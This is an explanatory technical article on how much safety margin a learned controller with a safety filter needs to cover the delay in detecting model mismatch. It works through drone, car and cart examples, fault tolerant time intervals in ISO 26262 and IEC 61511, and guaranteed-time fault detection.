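# Reserving safety margin for the time needed to detect model mismatch

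## What happens between a change in a system and the alarm?

In control engineering, a safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an automatically controlled machine will never enter certain states, such as a car leaving the road or a drone hitting a wall. The proof relies on a dynamics model, a rule that gives the system's next state from its current state and the control input. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error, have adopted these guarantees because a half-trained controller may issue almost any command. But the proof applies to the model, and the real system can change when a motor fails, a load shifts or the wind picks up. Control engineers call such a change a fault. If the real dynamics then differ from the model by more than the proof allows for, there is a model mismatch, which no test can detect immediately. The machine can stay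 safe until the mismatch is detected if it has already kept enough distance from the unsafe states, and this distance is called the reserved margin.

For example, a learned controller flies a drone that hovers beside a wall to inspect it. The drone's state is the set of numbers that determine how it will move under given commands, simplified here to its distance from the wall and its speed toward or away from it. A safety filter between the controller and the motors alters commands that would take the drone out of the states that the guarantee permits. The engineers who proved the filter safe assumed that the wind stays below a certain strength. Then a stronger wind starts blowing toward the wall.

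### What the proof covers

The safe set consists of the states that the guarantee permits. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) requires that the set exclude every failure state (for the drone, contact with the wall) and that, from each state in the set, some sequence of commands can keep the system inside it. If such commands exist for all future time, the safe set is also an invariant set, which means that the system never leaves it under a suitable controller. A drone that hasn't touched the wall is still outside the safe set if it is moving toward the wall too fast to stop or turn away. The paper illustrates this with a small car on a race track, where the safe positions draw in from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

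To find the edge of the safe set quickly, many filters use a barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the drone, h could be the distance that would remain to the wall after the hardest possible braking in the strongest wind assumed. The filter lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

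The function α is increasing and α(0) = 0, so the condition does not allow h to decrease at the edge of the safe set. The method relies on a theorem that a controller keeps the system inside the safe set permanently if it meets this condition everywhere in the set and its commands do not change too abruptly between nearby states.

The filter must check a command before issuing it, so it computes the rate of change of h from the model. Suppose the state changes at rate f under the model but at rate f + e in reality. Then h changes at rate ∇h·f + ∇h·e, where the gradient ∇h measures how strongly h responds to each component of the state. The filter checks only ∇h·f. At the edge, that term may be exactly zero, and then any error e that pushes toward the wall drives h below zero even though every command has passed the check. Robust filters subtract in advance the worst effect that an error within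 a stated bound could have. The same calculation applies to them if e is the part of the error beyond that bound, and the drone's error now exceeds it.

A theorem of the form "if the model is right, the system stays safe" implies neither safety nor a crash when strong wind makes the model wrong. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, regard this dependence on the model as the fundamental limitation of model-based safety analysis. A generous bound on model error shrinks the safe set and leaves the system less freedom to learn, but a tight bound may not cover the errors that occur in flight. A filter intervenes near the limits of performance, where models tend to be least reliable, for instance when tyres begin to slip, as Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*.

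*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly the scene by the wall. A small quadrotor hovered beside an obstacle while a fan pushed it toward the obstacle. With a barrier-function filter that used a fixed dynamics model, the drone crashed after about eight seconds. In another test, the drone had to fly past the obstacle to a goal. With the fixed model, it left the safe region in six of eight runs. When the same filter reselected its model using recent measurements, the drone stayed inside the region in all eight, so the fault lay in the fixed model rather than the filtering method.

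### From the gust to the recovery

When the wind exceeds the assumed bound, the learned controller and the filter keep computing with the old model while the stronger wind moves the drone. The detection delay is the time from the start of this mismatch to the alarm.

The next measurements put the drone a little closer to the wall than the model predicted. The difference between prediction and measurement is the residual. It is never quite zero, because sensors are noisy and even the permitted wind has gusts. A detector that responded to every fluctuation would raise many false alarms, interrupting the inspection while the assumed model still holds. Detectors therefore gather evidence over several measurements, which delays the alarm. AL-Sunni and colleagues faced this trade-off in their filter, which ranks candidate models by their prediction errors over the last few time steps. A long window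 smooths out the noise but reacts slowly, because it still holds data from before the change. If the window is a single step, one noisy reading can distort the ranking.

Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, use a stricter test. Their algorithm searches for any state and any noise within stated limits that could have produced the recorded inputs and outputs under the assumed model, and it reports a fault only if there are none. If the model and the noise limits are correct, such an alarm cannot be false. However, a change goes undetected for as long as permissible noise could explain it, and during that time the filter continues to approve commands using the old model.

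The alarm ends the detection delay and starts the reaction time, which lasts until the fallback controller acts. During this time, the software has to compute new commands and the motors have to respond to them. Meanwhile, the drone may still be following the last of the old commands in the new wind. The alarm indicates that the old model no longer fits, but it doesn't provide a new one.

Then the fallback controller, a cautious controller held ready for this case, takes over and tilts the drone away from the wall. Its model allows for a wider range of winds, but its guarantee, like the old one, holds only if the actual wind lies within the range its model covers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a single failure of sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. Even if the wind is within the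 wider range, the drone has already gathered speed toward the wall, and the fallback must cancel that speed, so the drone comes closest to the wall after the switch. The recovery is over once the drone has settled into a set of states that it can hold in the new wind.

In *Provably-Correct Fault Tolerant Control with Delayed Information*, Yang and Ozay use the term "uninformed execution horizon" for the time between a change in the system and the moment the controller learns of it. During this time, the controller applies the strategy made for the old system, while the system already follows new rules. They distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The system may break its requirements during the horizon, as when the drone hits the wall before the alarm. Or it may break none before the alarm, but by then be in a state from which no strategy can meet them.

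Fisac and colleagues tested the whole sequence on a real quadrotor. A learning controller followed a slow path up and down between floor and ceiling, under a safety override designed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground. It blew sideways, but staying level against it also disturbed the drone's vertical motion. In one version, a monitor used each new measurement to estimate the probability that the disturbance was still within the assumed bound, and handed control to the safe policy when that probability fell too low. With the monitor, the drone retreated from the disturbed air near the floor and stayed safe. Without it, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safety override was still active.

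The setting made the monitor's task easier. The fan's effect grew stronger toward the floor, so the mismatch increased gradually as the drone descended, and the drone could retreat to calmer air above. If wind filled the room, the drone would have neither the gradual increase nor calmer air to retreat to. The monitor's formal guarantee also covered only the drone's immediate surroundings.

### Safe now, already beyond recovery

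Actions that violate no constraint now can still lead a system into states from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state", which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as a state from which every feasible path eventually passes through a forbidden state. For example, an aeroplane that has flown up a valley too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of is in such a state, even though it is still undamaged.

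The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the changed system safe from then on. Membership depends on the particular fallback. For Berrueta and colleagues, a state is recoverable only if switching to the robot's recovery mode is proven to bring it safely back to its reference path. A state from which only some other maneuver would save the robot does not count. Membership also depends on the dynamics after the change. A drone that could have stopped short of a wall just before the wind rises may be unable to do so just after, even at the same distance and speed. Every state in the safe set has a way out under the assumed model, but some of those states may not be recoverable once the system changes.

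Yang and Ozay work through a toy system with five states that shows both kinds of loss. The state q5 is forbidden. In q1 the healthy system can continue its task, but after the fault no strategy can guarantee that the system avoids q5. A controller must therefore stay away from q1 even if it detects faults instantly. In q2 the controller of the healthy system has to choose action a to do its task. If the fault occurs there and the controller detects it at once, it can choose action b instead and remain safe. If detection is delayed, the controller still chooses a, which may lead the faulty system to q1. The delay therefore reduces the number of usable states from three to two.

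No improvement in the detector's accuracy would bring q2 back. A detector could never miss a change and never give a false alarm, yet still need a moment to decide. Until it decides, it does not affect the commands, so the drone flies the same path as it would without the detector. The detector's accuracy therefore does not limit how far the wind carries the drone before the decision.

A guarantee requires that, whenever the alarm may come, the system is still safe and the fallback controller can still recover it, allowing for the reaction time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, applies this condition to failures inside those systems. Detecting such a failure is useful only if the fail-safe response comes before the hazardous operation can reach the critical state. In the car industry,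 ISO 26262 defines the time available as the fault tolerant time interval, the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within this interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), current practice records the time of the fault definitively but leaves the onset of the hazard, which ends the interval, to subjective judgement.

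The alarm must come while there is still time to avoid the hazard. *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions* introduces sets of states from which a faulty system needs at least p time steps to reach any unsafe state. A drone in such a set can't use all p steps for detection, because it may spend the last of them drifting toward a wall, unable to stop.

To check the condition, an engineer computes the reachable set, which contains all states the system could be in after a given time under the disturbances and mismatches considered. Until the fallback acts, no reachable set may touch the wall, and when it acts, the reachable set must lie wholly inside the recoverable set. If the new wind may have any strength, the drone may be anywhere, and no margin is enough. A guarantee for the interval therefore needs a second, wider bound on how bad the change can be, to replace the one that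 has just failed. The size of the margin then depends on the length of the delay, if the delay has a bound at all. Anyone who alters the learned controller, the detector or the fallback has to examine detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends for robots that improve themselves.

### Detecting a change and identifying it

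Detection establishes that something has changed, and isolation identifies what changed. If the drone drifts toward the wall, the cause may be the wind or a failing motor. A sharp tilt saves the drone from the wind but could tip it over if it has only three working motors, so a fallback that suits only one of these causes has to wait for isolation.

Isolating a fault, or identifying which one occurred, takes more evidence than detecting it. Harirchi and colleagues first test the recorded data against the model of the healthy system. Once that model fails, they test the data against the model of each possible fault until only one fits. Detection and isolation therefore have separate delays, both measured from the start of the fault, and the isolation delay can be much longer if two faults have similar effects. Yang and Ozay's method keeps the healthy system one step inside its requirements,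 so that a breach of the stricter limit reveals a fault while the real limit still holds. That step is enough when only one fault can come next, but it may be too short to tell several possible faults apart.

The alternative is a fallback that can be used without knowing the cause. Yang and Ozay describe preparing one by finding an invariant set for each possible fault, keeping the system in the states common to all the sets, and using only commands that every set allows. The drone would then hover where it could survive both the wind and the failed motor, with movements gentle enough for either. Each fault added to the list can only shrink this common region. If no common region remains, the fallback has to wait until the fault is isolated, and the margin must cover the longer delay.

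## How much room does a delay of known length require?

The margin has to cover the farthest the system can travel before the fallback controller has it under control, so the calculation starts from the longest possible delay. Engineers can prove such a limit for some systems. Harirchi and colleagues, for example, derive the most measurements their test can need to report each fault on a given list. Below, T is the longest total delay, which is the detection delay plus the reaction time.

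### A drone pushed toward a wall

The drone is hovering at rest when a wind begins to accelerate it toward the wall at a rate d, which the dynamics model leaves out. Suppose that the old controller does nothing about this for the whole of T. By then the drone has covered a distance of ½dT² and has a speed of dT. The fallback controller now brakes with acceleration b, but the wind is still blowing, so the drone slows at a rate of only b − d. Anything that moves at speed v and slows at a constant rate r stops after a distance v²/(2r), so the drone needs another (dT)²/(2(b − d)) to stop. The reserved margin is the sum of the two distances:

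margin = ½dT² + (dT)²/(2(b − d)) = ½dT² · b/(b − d)

Fisac and colleagues designed their drone's safety override for d = 2 m/s². With that value and b = 4 m/s², a delay of 0.5 s needs a margin of 0.5 m, and a delay of 1 s needs 2 m. With the 1 s delay, the drone drifts 1 m before the fallback acts and another 1 m while it brakes. If the margin covered only the drift before the fallback acts, the drone would hit the wall at 2 m/s just as the fallback took over.

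The margin grows with the square of the delay, and even faster as the wind approaches the strength of the brakes. With T = 1 s and b = 4 m/s², a wind of d = 3 m/s² needs 6 m and a wind of d = 3.5 m/s² needs 14 m. If the wind can last indefinitely, no margin is enough when d ≥ b. When d equals b, the fallback cancels the wind but cannot remove the speed gained during the delay, so the drone coasts into the wall from any distance. When d exceeds b, the drone keeps accelerating under full braking, and even an instant alarm would not save it.

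If there is a limit on how long the wind lasts, the drone again needs only a finite amount of room. Suppose a gust of 5 m/s² blows for 2 s and the fallback takes over after 0.5 s. The drone moves 0.6 m before the fallback acts, 4.9 m while the gust is stronger than the brakes, and 2 m after the gust ends, so it needs 7.5 m of room.

### A drone already moving

If the drone is flying toward the wall at speed v when the wind begins, it covers an extra vT during the delay and has more speed to lose afterwards:

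margin = vT + ½dT² + (v + dT)²/(2(b − d))

At 1 m/s, with the same wind and brakes as before, the drone needs 1.75 m to stop if the delay is 0.5 s and 4.25 m if it is 1 s. In still air with no delay, it could stop in 0.125 m. A filter that relied on a still-air model might let the drone keep approaching until it was far too close to stop in the new wind.

By the formula, the required margin grows with the delay T at a rate of (v + dT) · b/(b − d). For the moving drone at T = 0.5 s, this rate is 4 m/s, so another 10 ms of computing adds 4 cm. Flying more slowly can replace a faster detector. Halving the approach speed to 0.5 m/s reduces the margin from 1.75 m to about 1.06 m, as much as cutting the delay from 0.5 s to 0.31 s would.

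Both formulas assume that the old controller adds no acceleration toward or away from the wall during the delay. A controller that holds position by feedback would counter the drift, so the true margin could be smaller. But a half-trained controller might accelerate toward the wall, and the filter might allow it because the old model still predicts a safe stop. If the filter allows an acceleration a toward the wall, d + a must replace d everywhere except in b − d, because a ends when the fallback takes over.

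### The condition for any system

A real drone can tip as well as drift, and the wind may come from any side, so one distance rarely describes the whole danger. Engineers then work with sets of states. A state x is admissible if, for every mismatch considered and every time t from 0 to T,

Reach(t, x) ⊆ S ∩ R

Here Reach(t, x) is the reachable set at time t when the changed system starts from x under the old controller, S is the safe set and R is the recoverable set for that mismatch. We check all values of t up to T because nobody knows in advance when the fallback will take over. For the drone by the wall, the longest delay is always the worst, so it is enough to check t = T. In other cases, an earlier takeover can be worse. For example, if the old controller is steering a drone around a bend in a corridor and the fallback can only brake in a straight line, a takeover in the middle of the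 bend may cause a crash that a takeover after the bend would not.

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller built around a version of this condition. The fault is a software crash, after which the motors keep following the last command they received. At the end of each 50 ms control cycle, a hardware timer restarts the computer if the critical software has not run on time. The restart takes up to 250 ms, so the system may have to stay safe for 300 ms under one command.

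A small verified program checks each command from the main controller, which may be an unverified neural network, before the command reaches the motors. The command must leave the system in a recoverable set after 50 ms, in case nothing fails, and after 300 ms, in case the computer restarts. Between those times the system must stay within its safety limits but need not be recoverable, because no controller could take over while the computer is booting. If the command fails the check, a verified base controller supplies another.

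The researchers tried this with injected software faults on a simulated pendulum balanced upright and on a laboratory helicopter. They also rewrote the computer's start-up procedure to cut its duration from seconds to under 250 ms. A longer restart shrinks the recoverable set and may empty it, in which case the only remedies are faster hardware or looser safety limits. Their physical model stays correct because only the computer fails. After a motor failure or a change in wind, the checks would have to use the reachable sets of the changed system.

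The same condition can yield a time instead of a set of states. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for automated cars, tests trajectories that follow the current plan and then switch to an escape maneuver. The "last safe intervention time" is the latest switching time that keeps all predicted risk below a threshold. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, derives a similar remaining time from the value of a barrier function. In both cases, the time left must be at least T under the changed dynamics, but a prediction from the old model may overstate the time left.

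Some designs guarantee only that the system will eventually reach the recoverable set. In *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021), random disturbances may leave the system outside this set when the detector reports the fault, and a further mechanism then ensures that it eventually enters.

### Working backwards from the recoverable set

Engineers can find the admissible states by computing which states lead into the recoverable set after a delay of T, whatever the disturbance. In the wind, the drone is recoverable if its distance from the wall is at least v²/(2(b − d)). At the start of the delay, it was slower by dT and farther from the wall by the distance it has covered since. Writing the inequality in terms of those earlier values gives the formula for the moving drone.

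Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to search for the margin. *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2021) covers systems that change mode some time after the controller decides to switch. In its example, a controller must keep the water in a tank between 20 and 90 degrees, but the heater responds 2 s late. In one run, the controller decides to switch the heater off at 68.9 degrees, and the water reaches 71.1 degrees before the heater goes off. If the controller waited until 90 degrees, the water would exceed the limit.

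One algorithm divides the states into small boxes and follows each box forward through the delay under every permitted disturbance. It keeps a box if all of it stays within the limits and ends in the target set. If only part of the box ends there, the algorithm divides the box and tries again, down to a minimum size. To reduce computation, it first calculates how far any state could travel during the delay and ignores boxes farther than that from the target. The result may leave out some admissible states near the edge, so the region it finds may be smaller than necessary, but it is still safe.

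The fault may occur at any time, so while the system is healthy, its controller must always be able to keep it within the admissible states. One backward computation is not enough to ensure this. Jagtap and colleagues ensure it for linear systems by repeated pruning. They start with all states inside the safety limits and keep only those from which a single command leads back into the set both after one cycle and after a cycle plus a restart. Removing states may make others inadmissible, so they repeat the step until the set stops shrinking or is empty. They also limit the number of rounds, because for some systems the pruning never ends.

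A larger recoverable set leaves room for a longer delay. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how to grow one from a "backup set" of plainly safe states, such as a vehicle standing still in a safe place. A spacecraft cannot stop, so its backup set may be a group of safe orbits. The recoverable set includes every state from which the backup controller safely reaches the backup set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes an enlarged set of this kind and uses it as the new backup set. Such a set helps against a mismatch only if its states are still safe after the mismatch occurs.

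### When only the size of the error is known

Suppose an engineer knows only that, at any given state, the real rate of change differs from the model's by at most δ. Once the real state has moved away from the predicted one, there is a second error, because even a perfect model gives different rates for different states. The model's Lipschitz constant L limits this second error to at most Lz, where z is the distance between the two states. For example, if L is 2 per second, the model's velocities at two positions 1 cm apart differ by at most 2 cm/s.

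Let z be the distance between the real and the predicted state, which is zero when the mismatch begins. The two errors together give

rate of change of z ≤ Lz + δ

and the fastest growth that this allows leads, after a delay of T, to

z ≤ (δ/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

If the predicted state at the end of the delay lies at least this far inside the recoverable set, the real state is recoverable too. With L = 2 per second and δ = 0.5 m/s, the bound is 0.43 m after 0.5 s, 1.6 m after 1 s, and more than 13 m after 2 s. The direct error δT accounts for only 0.25 m of the bound at 0.5 s and 0.5 m at 1 s.

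Bounds of this kind are often far too large because L limits how much the rates at two states can differ, regardless of whether the difference drives the states apart or together. For example, suppose a device with L = 2 per second always moves back toward its set position, at a speed per second of twice its distance from that position. The same error of 0.5 m/s pushes this device only 0.16 m away in 0.5 s and 0.22 m in 1 s, and never more than 0.25 m. For linear systems, Bai and colleagues avoid part of this excess with a growth bound, which limits how far two possible states can separate. Their bound replaces the single constant with a matrix. The entries for the effect of each variable on itself keep their sign, so a variable that returns to its set position makes the bound smaller.

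A single constant also treats all directions of the state alike. For the drone by the wall, whose state consists of distance in metres and speed in metres per second, L is 1 and δ is 2. The formula then allows an error of 3.4 m after 1 s, although the wind can move the drone by only 1 m in that time. Most of the early error is in speed, but a bound on the combined error can't separate speed from distance.

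Set computations recover much of this room. They carry the whole reachable set forward in short steps, using the dynamics at the states the set has reached and tracking each variable separately. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) does this while a vehicle is driving. Its algorithm computes the set with coarse steps first, then starts again with finer ones if time remains. But the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as Jagtap and colleagues warn about their own grid method. That method checks safety only at certain instants, and they use a Lipschitz constant only to shrink the safe set slightly to cover the time in between. Such a bound wastes little room over short steps. In the example with L = 2 per second, the exponential bound exceeds δT by only about 5% over 50 ms.

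Some faults do cause exponential growth. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) considers a fault that makes the control loop of one vehicle in a team unstable. The vehicle's state then grows exponentially, so a limit on it, such as a maximum speed or diving depth, determines the latest moment at which a new controller can take over. In such a system, extra room adds little time. With the numbers above, doubling the margin from 1.6 m to 3.2 m extends the permitted delay only from 1 s to 1.3 s, so a faster detector usually helps more than a larger margin.

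Both d and δ describe a change that has not happened yet, so nobody can measure them in advance. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers the case where engineers alter a system and have no data from the new version. Under its method, they enlarge the model's uncertainty by judgement or past experience and repeat the reachability analysis. This gives them a quick and cautious check, but no statistical guarantee until they have enough measurements of the changed system.

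### Time budgets in engineering standards

The car and chemical industries already allow for this delay, though they usually start from the time available instead of the distance. In cars, the time to detect a fault plus the time to react to it must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval defined in ISO 26262, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains.

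The reaction in this standard lasts until the vehicle is in a safe state, which may be well after the fallback starts to act. If the drone hovers 1 m from the wall and the wind accelerates it toward the wall at 2 m/s², it hits after 1 s, which is its fault tolerant time interval. By the margin formula, the fallback must start braking within 0.71 s. An engineer who counted the reaction as finished when braking began might accept a delay of 0.9 s, and the drone would crash. If the safe state is a standstill, the standard's rule is stricter than the formula. This drone takes as long to stop as it spent accelerating, so to stop within 1 s it would have to start braking within 0.5 s.

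According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. In *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021) reverse the drone calculation for trucks. They choose the greatest acceptable distance a truck may travel because of a malfunction, then calculate the time from that distance and the truck's measured motion. Stakeholders who disagree about the risk can then discuss it as a distance in metres. The method in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* covers more situations because it computes a hazard score between 0 and 100 from distance, relative speed, acceleration and surroundings. Engineers inject a fault in tests or simulations, measure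 how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard as its interval.

The time budget also affects the car's design. In the driving system described in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), each safety goal has its own time interval, and every sequence of steps that switches to the backup must finish within it. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* points out that delays add up when a function is spread over many components. A central computer shortens these delays but creates a single point of failure.

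Refineries and chemical plants follow another standard, IEC 61511. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) describes how that edition defines the process safety time, which runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. A safety function is an automatic protection, such as a sensor and valve that shut off the fuel to an overheating vessel. It must detect the failure and finish acting early enough to allow for any lag in the process, such as the time a hot vessel takes to cool after the valve closes. This lag corresponds to the drone's braking distance. In a podcast on the standard, the consultancy Kenexis quotes the clause that requires each safety function to have a stated response time short enough to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time.

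*Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, divides the process safety time at the trip point, the reading at which the safety function starts to act. A trip point closer to normal operation leaves more time for the response but causes more false alarms.

### The safe distance between two cars

The best-known distance rule with a delay built in comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In its simplest case, a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes at up to a_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ to start braking, and in the meantime it may even accelerate at up to a_accel. After that it brakes at a_min or harder. The smallest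 safe distance is

v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)²/(2a_min) − v_f²/(2a_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. The proof takes a_min to be smaller than a_max. The gap between the cars is then smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so it is enough to compare the stopping distances. If the front car is standing still, the formula becomes the one for the moving drone, with the wind d as the acceleration during the delay and b − d as the braking afterwards.

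Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², a_min = 4 m/s² and a_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 40.4 m. With no response time it would be 25 m, so the half second adds about 15 m.

The rule also requires the car to brake once this distance has become too short and the response time has passed. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the general pattern as a condition a car can check instantly, paired with a maneuver that is safe whenever the condition holds. The recoverable set and the fallback controller are related in the same way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to confirm that cars obeying the rule along a lane do not collide.

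That proof depends on the assumed accelerations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that an accident may happen if the front car brakes harder than a_max. Assuming a very large a_max removes this risk, but every car must then keep the distance it would need behind a stationary one (65.4 m in the example), and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set the assumed accelerations, with different values for wet or icy roads.

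The response time ρ covers a delay in reacting to the other car, which the model already allows for, but not a change in the rear car itself. If a fault weakens the rear car's brakes from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises from 40.4 m to 58.8 m. A car following at exactly the old distance is 18 m too close from the moment the fault occurs, so it needed that extra room beforehand.

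## When can an alarm be guaranteed within a fixed time?

The margin formulas use the longest possible delay. Engineers can prove an upper limit on the detection part of that delay if a faulty system cannot keep producing measurements that a healthy system could also have produced.

### Refuting a model

The proof builds on the test that Harirchi and colleagues use, in which the data refute the assumed model when no noise within stated limits can explain them. The detector repeats this test after each new measurement, using only the last T measurements and the commands issued in that time. (T now counts measurements, not seconds.)

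Without limits on the noise, the test can no longer rule out false alarms. If the noise follows a bell curve, every reading is possible under the model, though some are very unlikely. In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) compute the set of model parameters that fit such data, but this set contains the true parameters only with high probability. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) likewise limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, without reducing it to zero.

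In *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa (2024) apply refutation to a ship's thrusters. A number between 0 and 1 describes the health of each thruster. Every measurement rules out some values, and the detector raises the alarm when no value fits all the measurements so far. In a simulation, the right thruster fell to 20% of its strength at 20 s and the alarm came at 20.56 s. To save computing time, the method encloses the set of remaining values in a simpler shape, which adds delay but no false alarms. With a plain box, the alarm came only at 21 s, because the larger set took longer to become empty. Both times come from one simulated fault, and Tsolakis and colleagues prove no upper limit on the delay.

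### Measurements that fit both models

To prove a limit, an engineer has to describe the fault as well as the healthy system. Harirchi and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the fault as a second dynamics model. They call it T-detectable if no sequence of T inputs and measurements is possible under both models:

B_T(healthy) ∩ B_T(faulty) = ∅

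Here B_T(model) is the set of all such sequences that the model can produce. To check a given T, a computer tries to build a counterexample, which consists of one healthy and one faulty trajectory with the same inputs and the same measurements. For models in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and input plus a constant, it looks for a solution to

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + f

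x′(k+1) = A′ x′(k) + B′ u(k) + f′

C x(k) + η(k) = C′ x′(k) + η′(k)

at every step k from 0 to T − 1. The primes mark the faulty model, u is the shared input and η is the measurement noise. The third line makes the measurements agree. All states, inputs and noise values must stay within their stated limits. If a solution exists, a detector that saw those measurements could not tell which model produced them, so T is too small. If there is no solution, the fault is T-detectable.

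Many machines also switch between modes, such as pump on and pump off. Harirchi and Ozay add binary variables that select the modes at each step, which turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program. Standard solvers can prove that such a program has no solution. Before the machine runs, the engineer starts with T = 1 and raises it by one until the solver finds no counterexample.

If measurement i is the first from the faulty system and the fault persists, measurements i to i + T − 1 all come from the faulty model. By T-detectability, no healthy trajectory fits them. When the last of them arrives, the detector tests exactly these T measurements, so it must raise the alarm then if it has not already done so. The fault may have begun just after measurement i − 1, so the time from fault to alarm is at most T sampling intervals plus the time needed to compute the test. Adding the reaction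 time gives the total delay for the margin formulas.

A finite T also keeps the test small enough to run repeatedly. Without a finite T, the detector might need all the data since the start to guarantee catching a fault, and the calculation would keep growing as the machine ran.

### A cart with a slipping wheel

One case simple enough to solve by hand is a cart on a rail that is commanded to move forward by u = 10 cm between consecutive measurements. The cart moves exactly that far when healthy, but loses a fraction p of each movement when a wheel slips. The position sensor's error is at most ε.

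Suppose that the same T readings fit both models. At each reading, the healthy position and the faulty position must both lie within ε of the measured value, so they differ by at most 2ε. The healthy position may start 2ε behind the faulty one and finish 2ε ahead, which means that it can gain at most 4ε over the whole window. It gains pu per step, and there are T − 1 steps between T readings. Both models can therefore fit only if

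(T − 1) p u ≤ 4ε

and the smallest T that guarantees detection is the first whole number above 1 + 4ε/(pu).

| Movement lost | T if the sensor errs by up to 2 cm | T if the sensor errs by up to 4 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 |
| 1% | 82 | 162 |

For small faults, T is roughly proportional to the noise limit and inversely proportional to the size of the fault. T describes the worst case, in which the sensor's error drifts from one extreme to the other at the rate that hides the slipping. If the sensor were exact throughout, the detector would find the 10% loss at the sixth reading instead of the tenth.

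A long detection delay does not always require a large margin. With the 2 cm sensor, a cart that loses half of each movement falls at most 10 cm behind before the alarm, and one that loses 1% falls at most 8.1 cm behind. The smaller fault takes 81 steps to detect instead of 2, but it makes the cart fall behind more slowly.

The same holds for the drone by the wall. Suppose that sensors measure only its position, almost continuously and to within ε, and that the old model includes no wind. Under that model, a drone without acceleration commands moves at a constant speed, so its position over time is a straight line. A steady wind of acceleration d bends the line into a parabola. Over a time t, the best straight line misses the parabola by up to dt²/16. Once this exceeds 2ε, no trajectory allowed by the old model fits the measurements, so detection takes at most √(32ε/d). For ε = 1 cm and d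 = 2 m/s², that is 0.4 s. Adding a reaction time of 0.1 s gives a total delay of 0.5 s, which requires the 0.5 m of margin calculated earlier.

A wind of 0.5 m/s² takes up to 0.8 s to detect. In both winds, the drone drifts ½dt² = 16ε, or 16 cm, before the alarm. A more accurate sensor reduces this drift. Using older readings also reduces it. If the drone had hovered for some time before the gust, a test that included those readings could rule out a steady drift and would need only half as long to detect the wind.

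### Two heating and cooling systems

Harirchi and Ozay applied their method to a simulated building with four rooms, heated by two pumps through two concrete slabs. Sensors measured the temperatures of the rooms and slabs every five minutes. The fault was a valve stuck halfway, which halved the heat flow from the second pump. It was hard to notice because the temperatures could stay within their usual range. The solver took 37 s to establish that T = 8 samples were enough to detect the fault, which guaranteed an alarm within 40 minutes. In the simulation, the fault began at sample 51 and the detector found it at sample 53.

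The choice of sensors mattered more than their number. In a comparison of five sets, the four that measured the slab heated by the second pump needed 6 or 7 samples. One of them had only three sensors. The remaining set measured all four rooms but neither slab, and needed more than 100 samples. Without noise or uncertainty, the room sensors alone would have needed only 2. (The comparison gives 6 for the full set of sensors, and the paper does not explain the difference from 8.)

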